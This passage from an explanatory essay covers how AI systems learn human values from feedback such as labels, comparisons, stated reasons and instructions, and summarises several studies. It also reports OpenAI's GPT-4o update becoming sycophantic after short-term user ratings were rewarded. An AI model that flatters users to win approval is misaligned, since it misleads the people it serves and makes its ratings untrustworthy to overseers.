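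A designer can change people's replies without explaining anything about the learner's beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes rewording the question people answer when they compare two behaviours, to try to make their answers fit the model of choice that the learner assumes. The new wording led to near-optimal behaviour more often with one such model, but brought no consistent improvement with another that was based on regret.

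### Why the results differ

Explanations seem to help when they supply something people need for their reply. The scouts' users had to judge lines on a half-covered map, and one sentence about what a route was for was associated with much better teaching. Ghai and colleagues mention an earlier questionnaire study by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled more accurately when they saw key details of the item and the system's guess. The people who labelled incomes needed to know more about the customers, and a chart of the program's reasoning was a poor substitute. The people who sorted sports emails already knew the answers, so they probably had less need for an explanation.

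The feedback channel determines whether people need to know about the learner itself. "Less weight on marriage" is relative feedback, so people need to see the current weight to give it sensibly. The same is true of dragging a word's bar up or down in EluciDebug. A label, or the name of a word that should matter, is absolute feedback, which people can give without any explanation. If this is right, explaining the learner's weights should help most when people can adjust them. The studies are consistent with this, but none compared people who could see the weights they were adjusting with people who couldn't.

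Such a comparison would need far more people than most of these studies had. Suppose researchers vary both explanations and replies across four groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that explanations help half a standard deviation more with the richer replies, they would need about 125 people in each group. The income experiment, with 12 in each group, is too small to show whether the two-point advantage of seeing only the profile was real, or whether explanations mislead people who know little about the subject.

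Drift towards the model would also be harder to notice in value learning. Ghai and colleagues could check every label against the census. But a robot might tell a user who has never weighed speed against exploration that the two matter equally to them, and the user might accept its plans from then on. The robot's estimate and the user's replies would then match whether the robot had learned the user's values or the user had adopted the robot's guess. The scouts' users were largely protected from this because the screen showed their mission. For people without such a reference, designers could test two precautions that Ghai and colleagues suggest: asking for a person's own judgement before showing the explanation, or showing only part of the explanation so that it doesn't give away the learner's answer.

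## What reasons and instructions in words add

People who taught Ghai and colleagues' income program wrote over a hundred usable comments about how it should weigh details such as marriage, but the program used none of them. It learned only from labels, which record what someone decided but not why. Yes-or-no answers also leave out the reason. So do preferences between two options, because any feature on which the options differ could be the reason.

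Suppose a user tells a robot which of two routes they prefer, and the routes differ in eight features, such as length, noise and the number of stairs. The choice gives the robot at most 1 bit of information. If the robot assumes that one feature decided the choice and considers all eight equally likely, hearing which one gives it log₂(8), or 3 bits.

When a user chooses between two options and adds "because it avoids the stairs", a robot that can recognise stairs learns the reason directly. Three more well-chosen comparisons could in principle provide the same information, if the robot could arrange them.

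### Ratings without reasons

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update had this gap, but OpenAI blames them only partly for the model's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked useful on its own.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not estimate how much the ratings contributed, and it still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case therefore shows that ratings can reward the wrong quality, but not that ratings alone made the model sycophantic.

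### From remarks to value weights

To learn from a remark, a system has to work out what the remark is about and how favourable it is. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that does this for ordinary chat messages. It first sorts messages into three kinds:

| Message | What the learner takes it to be about | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
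| "Keep it up excellent" (praise or criticism) | Everything it has just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" (an instruction after the fact) | The objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" (a description) | Light-blue squares | +13 |

The scores come from a standard program that rates how positive a text sounds, which the researchers rescaled to run from −30 to 30. The learner then assumes that

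score = f · w + noise

where w lists the value of each kind of object and f lists how large a part each kind plays in what the message is about. Finding the weights that best explain the scores is a form of linear regression.

The learner starts with an estimated value of 0 for every kind of object, with a standard deviation of 5. With the noise level that the researchers chose, the message about light-blue squares moves their estimated value to about 12.7. If the learner had instead just collected equal numbers of light-blue and pink squares, and the teacher wrote "Keep it up excellent", both estimates would rise to about 16.3. Like a button press, this praise leaves out the reason, so the learner would be fairly sure of the average value of the two kinds but would know no more than before about which was worth more.

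No object in the game was worth more than 10, so both estimates are too high. The sentiment program measures how enthusiastic a sentence sounds, which is only loosely related to how much the writer values something. The learner can use the description to identify which objects are good, but cannot reliably estimate how good they are from it.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues first recruited 104 pairs of people. One person in each pair had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, without knowing what each shape was worth. The other could see the values and then had unlimited time to send chat messages. Each pair played ten levels.

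Most episodes (63%) contained praise or criticism, 34% contained descriptions and 6% contained instructions. Teachers mostly described the objects early on and switched to praise as the scores improved. They could therefore have given much of this feedback with buttons, but the descriptions came mostly when the learner had learned the least.

The researchers then paired another 148 people with one of three artificial learners. One took messages literally. Another was a small neural network trained on the earlier conversations. The third added two rules to the literal learner. It treated a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise for pink circles, and it lowered its estimates for anything the teacher hadn't mentioned. These rules are a rough form of pragmatic reading, since we expect a helpful teacher to mention what matters.

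| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| With the two pragmatic rules | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as the human learners, even though the humans could also see their own scores. It beat the literal learner by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The study shows that a fairly simple system can learn from chat, but not how much the chat added, because no group taught with buttons alone.

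People teaching with free text seem to have used what they saw of the learner's progress. The researchers had also tested the three learners on messages from the first experiment, which people had written for somebody else. Scores improved faster over the ten levels with teachers who could watch the learner and respond to it than with these earlier messages (p = 0.02), although the overall averages did not differ significantly. This fits the view that understanding the learner helps more when teachers can say more, but the two sets of teachers came from different recruitment sites and may have differed in other ways.

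The learner needed a lot of preparation to interpret messages. The researchers labelled 685 messages by hand to teach it the three kinds of message, and wrote rules to match words such as "magenta" to the right colour. They also chose shapes and colours that are easy to name. The neural network needed no such rules, but it misread descriptions of what was bad because it had seen few of them. Current language models can handle more varied wording, but a learner still has to connect the words to something it can measure.

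### Instructions and descriptions

"Take the left corridor" and "I care more about speed than exploration" might lead the robot down the same corridor today, but it can use only the second to decide what to do in another building. The 2022 paper *How to talk so AI will learn* works out when each kind of statement is more useful.

Sumers and colleagues imagine a guide advising a tourist who picks mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns, and each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. Every patch offers three kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of a colour or pattern, such as "blue is −2".

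How useful a statement is depends on how many patches the tourist will visit before getting more advice, a number called the horizon, H:

usefulness = (1/H) × value in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average value in later patches

When H = 1, only the current patch counts, and an instruction is hard to beat because it can name the best mushroom there. But if all combinations of three mushrooms are equally likely, that mushroom will be in only a third of later patches, and a tourist who takes the instruction literally will have to guess in the others. A description of one colour helps whenever some but not all of the mushrooms in a patch have that colour, which happens in three quarters of patches. Descriptions therefore become more useful, compared with instructions, the longer the tourist will be alone.

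People seem to know without being told when to give instructions and when to give descriptions. Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to each advise 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. Participants mostly chose instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more, and 96 of the 99 used both. They didn't see what the tourists did with the advice. A good description doesn't depend on what the tourist already believes, so people could give one without knowing those beliefs.

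The researchers' model of a helpful guide did not fit people perfectly. It predicted that guides would exaggerate when that would improve the tourist's choices, for example by saying spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1. Participants often chose the true statement even when an exaggeration would have earned more. That makes them better teachers for a system that is learning their values, because it can rely more on the numbers they state.

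The learner can also use the kind of statement as a clue. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about this patch, while a description suggests a longer view. One of the learners in the study worked out the likely horizon and the guide's values together:

| Learner | Average value of later choices, after one statement | Value lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | | 12.1 |
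| Takes the statement literally | 0.79 | 10.2 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of one patch | 0.83 | 9.8 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of four patches | 0.91 | 9.7 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.6 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.4 |

In the last column, the learners could also learn from the mushrooms they picked, and their loss is measured against always picking the best mushroom. A single piece of advice reduced this loss by 16% for the literal learner and by up to 22% for a pragmatic one. Most of the pragmatic gain came from instructions. When told to take the spotted red mushroom, a literal learner only obeys, while a pragmatic one also infers that spotted red is worth more than the other two options.

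Unlike the demonstrations that Milli and Dragan studied, these statements were safer to read pragmatically than literally, even when the learner assumed the wrong horizon. One reason may be that participants had far less room to depart from the model. They chose from drop-down menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions, which limited each message to 4.6 bits. The results show what different statements are worth once the learner understands them, but don't cover the problem of understanding free text.

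### Attaching a reason to a choice

People can also keep the simple comparison and add a sentence explaining their choice. An earlier method, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), asked people which features mattered and then which of the two options was better on each of them. Hwang and colleagues point out that this method needs a designer to list the features first and was tested on fairly simple problems. Their own method accepts a reason as free text and needs no list.

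The method represents both the robot's behaviour and the reason as lists of numbers, which can be thought of as arrows in a space with many dimensions. A ready-made language model produces the arrow for the reason, ψ, and the learner trains a network to produce the arrow for the behaviour, φ. It then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

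The value of the behaviour splits in the same way, into a part along the reason and a remaining part. During training, the part along the reason has to account for the person's choice by itself. In the strict version of the method, the remaining part must be the same for both options. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because the box is larger", the learner can't explain the choice by colour, since any preference for red would make the remaining part differ between the boxes.

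To test this, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of these tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and checked how often the learner gave the higher value to handling the larger cube. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Feedback and method | Learner given numerical data about the scene | Learner given camera images |
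|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with an adapted version of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Comparisons and reasons, strict version of the new method | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| Comparisons and reasons, looser version | 81.9% | 98.5% |

With numerical data, reasons made little difference on average, and the looser version did worse than comparisons alone. With images, reasons removed nearly all the errors. A red cube fills much of a picture with red, so a learner given images is especially likely to take colour as the explanation. A learner trained on images of only the picking task, where the larger cube was always red, favoured the wrong cube five times out of six after the swap.

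Training on several tasks already protects a learner to some extent, because a preference for red fits the picking task but not the pushing one. With just two tasks and numerical data, the learner had less of this protection and reasons helped more, raising accuracy on picking from 60% to 82%.

Adding more comparisons did not make up for the lack of reasons. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task in the two-task version, learners without the new method improved only slightly before levelling off. Every new comparison had the same link between colour and size, so the data still fit the same two explanations. The strict version of the new method reached 91.3% accuracy on picking.

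Writing a reason for every choice would take a lot of effort and may not be necessary. When a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, the strict version was still right on picking 78.3% of the time. Presumably a few reasons are enough to show the learner that size matters, and the remaining comparisons can then refine what it has learned about size. The wording of the reasons mattered little. Replacing one standard sentence with 16 variants, such as "smaller cube is not picked", slightly improved the result.

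In all of these tests, software stood in for people, choosing the better option and giving the reason. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct and always about size. Real people often have several reasons but mention only one. Someone who prefers a route "because it's faster" may also like the view, and the strict method would force the learner to treat the view as irrelevant to the choice.

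The looser version allows for this because it requires only that the stated reason explain more of the choice than everything else does. In another set of tests, the software drew its reasons from several possibilities, favouring whichever had contributed most to the difference in value. Real reasons are more likely to resemble this mixture than the single repeated sentence about size. The researchers also linked the background colour to the better behaviour and then reversed that link. On two pushing tasks, the looser version was right 79% and 90% of the time, and the strict one 71% and 76%. Separate learners trained on comparisons alone were right 23% and 11% of the time.

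### Vague and mistaken reasons

An occasional mistake reduces the information in a reason less than it does in a yes or a no. If the user names the right one of the eight suspect features 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random, the reason still conveys 1.7 bits, more than any single yes-or-no reply could. At 50% accuracy it conveys 0.6 bits, whereas a yes or no that is right half the time conveys nothing. The learner has to know the error rate to get this benefit. Habitual mistakes are worse, because a user who always mentions speed because it sounds sensible would teach the robot a false value, and asking for more reasons would only strengthen it.

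Instructions can also be vague. If someone steers a car away from a traffic cone and says "stay away", the words don't make clear whether they mean the cone or the puddle next to it. The steering is ambiguous too, because avoiding one object changes the car's distance to everything else. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two signals so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

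A language model reads the remark and reports which features it concerns, how far their weights should move, and how confident it is. For each feature, the learner then updates its weight θ:

θ ← θ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the person's steering changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model inferred from the person's remark. σ² is larger when the model is less confident. Λ measures how strongly the learner's current weight resists change, and is small for features the remark is about.

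For example, if Λ = 1 and a clear remark has a σ² of 0.1, the learner relies about 91% on the words and 9% on the steering. If a vague remark has a σ² of 9, the split is 10% to 90%. These values are illustrative. If the remark isn't about a feature, Λ is large and the weight hardly changes.

In a simulated robot-arm task, physical corrections alone left an average error of 0.10 in the learned weights. Adding words reduced it to 0.04, and the learner did just as well when it updated its weights from the words alone. But the simulated remarks referred directly to the robot's features. When 15 people without special training taught a simulated car, many said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't mention any of the features the car was weighing. With these people, combining words and steering gave significantly lower error than words alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040).

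"Move to the right lane" is an instruction in the same sense as in the mushroom example, because it tells the car what to do here but leaves it to infer whether the person was worried about the cone, the puddle or another car. Even the version that learned from words alone had some help with this inference, because its language model received information about what the person's steering had changed. In simulations without that information, the learner learned less from the words.

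The system also treats every remark as a request to adjust the current weights. This works better for relative feedback such as "stay further away", which people can give after watching the car pass too close, than for absolute statements such as "cones matter more to me than puddles".

Processing a remark took about three to six seconds, including recording, transcription and two calls to a language model. Christiano and colleagues' raters could answer a comparison in three to five seconds. The system therefore has to learn more from a remark than from a comparison to justify the wait, although the developers expect faster models to cut the delay to under a second. Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use than steering alone, but they rated it as more understandable and more collaborative, and ranked it above both alternatives. They were reproducing driving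 behaviour that the researchers had shown them, so they did not need to work out what they themselves valued.

### When words shorten the learning

Some remarks contain no more information than a score. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, set out mathematically how the content of feedback affects how long learning takes. Their main example is a solution with several steps, where the learner has to get every step right. The same reasoning applies to a robot looking for the one correct route through ten junctions, each with four possible directions. After each wrong route, a teacher could reply in four ways:

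| Reply | How the difficulty grows, for L steps with S options each | Most wrong routes before the right one, for ten junctions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | Sᴸ | 1,048,575 | about 524,000 |
| "Your first mistake was at junction 3" | S × L | 30 | 15 |
| "At junction 3, you should have gone left" | L | 10 | 7.5 |
| The whole correct route | Does not grow | 1 | 1 |

The second column comes from the paper, and the others follow from counting if every route is equally likely. A plain "wrong" rules out one route in a million. If the teacher names the junction, the robot can keep everything before it and try another direction there, which takes at most three wrong attempts per junction. If the teacher also gives the right direction, the robot makes at most one mistake per junction.

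Much of this gap comes from scoring the route as all right or all wrong. If the teacher instead gave only the number of correct turns, the robot could change one turn at a time, see whether the number went up or down, and find the route after about 20 wrong attempts at most. A grade that gives credit for partial success can therefore be nearly as useful as a remark. Value weights are also easier to learn than this route, since a well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities.

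Xu, Nie and colleagues prove a more modest result for words in general. If feedback on an action lets the learner tell apart any two theories that predict different scores for it, then learning from the feedback is no harder, by their measure of difficulty, than learning from scores. Words do no harm under this condition, but they may not help. "Not great, two out of five" meets the condition but adds nothing to the number. In the researchers' example, a learner guesses coin tosses and hears "match" or "miss", which is one bit whether it is given as a word or a number. The feedback becomes more useful if the teacher adds that the coin seems to favour tails.

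The proof also assumes that the learner can check whether a theory is consistent with a remark, that the remarks aren't misleading on average, and that the true theory is among those it considers. The first assumption could fail if the language model that interprets the remarks misreads them. Xu, Nie and colleagues allow for small errors of this kind, but not for consistent misunderstanding. Their experiments, in which a language model played Battleship and Minesweeper, compared ways of using feedback and did not test whether words teach more than scores.

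Telling a robot the right action can make a task easy without revealing what anyone values. If the user gives the robot the whole route, it can reach the exit at once. But many different weights could make that route the best one, so the robot may still not know how to choose in another building. Xu, Nie and colleagues discuss such a case as a limitation of their measure, which rates the problem as infinitely hard because the feedback never reveals the rewards. That rating is misleading for a system that only has to act, but closer to the truth for one that is supposed to learn values. So an instruction that ends the current search can teach the robot less about values than a description that doesn't.

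### Asking for the reason with yes-or-no questions

A reason can be expressed as several coarse answers, one for each feature, which together can convey what a single verdict leaves out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* collected reasons by asking a separate question about each feature. In *QuickLAP*, a language model turns a remark into a yes or no for each feature, depending on whether the remark is about that feature.

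Suppose a developer lists 20 qualities that a chatbot's answer might have. A user comments that an answer was accurate but too long and hard to follow. Picking out three of the 20 qualities can convey up to 10.2 bits of information, and judging each one good or bad can add up to 3 more bits. A thumbs-down on the same answer carries at most one bit. A form with three boxes for each quality (good, bad and not important here) would record everything in that comment that the developer can use, and nobody would have to interpret the wording.

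Filling in 20 rows for every answer would be tiresome, so a language model could fill in the form from a written comment instead. That would bring back the risk of misreading, but the person could quickly check the result. Converting Lee and colleagues' comments on drawings this way would lose more, because they also specify what to change.

A form can only record qualities that somebody thought to list. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, it had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, which pointed to a problem the ratings had missed. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong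 decision. However, "slightly off" was too vague to identify the problem, and some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.
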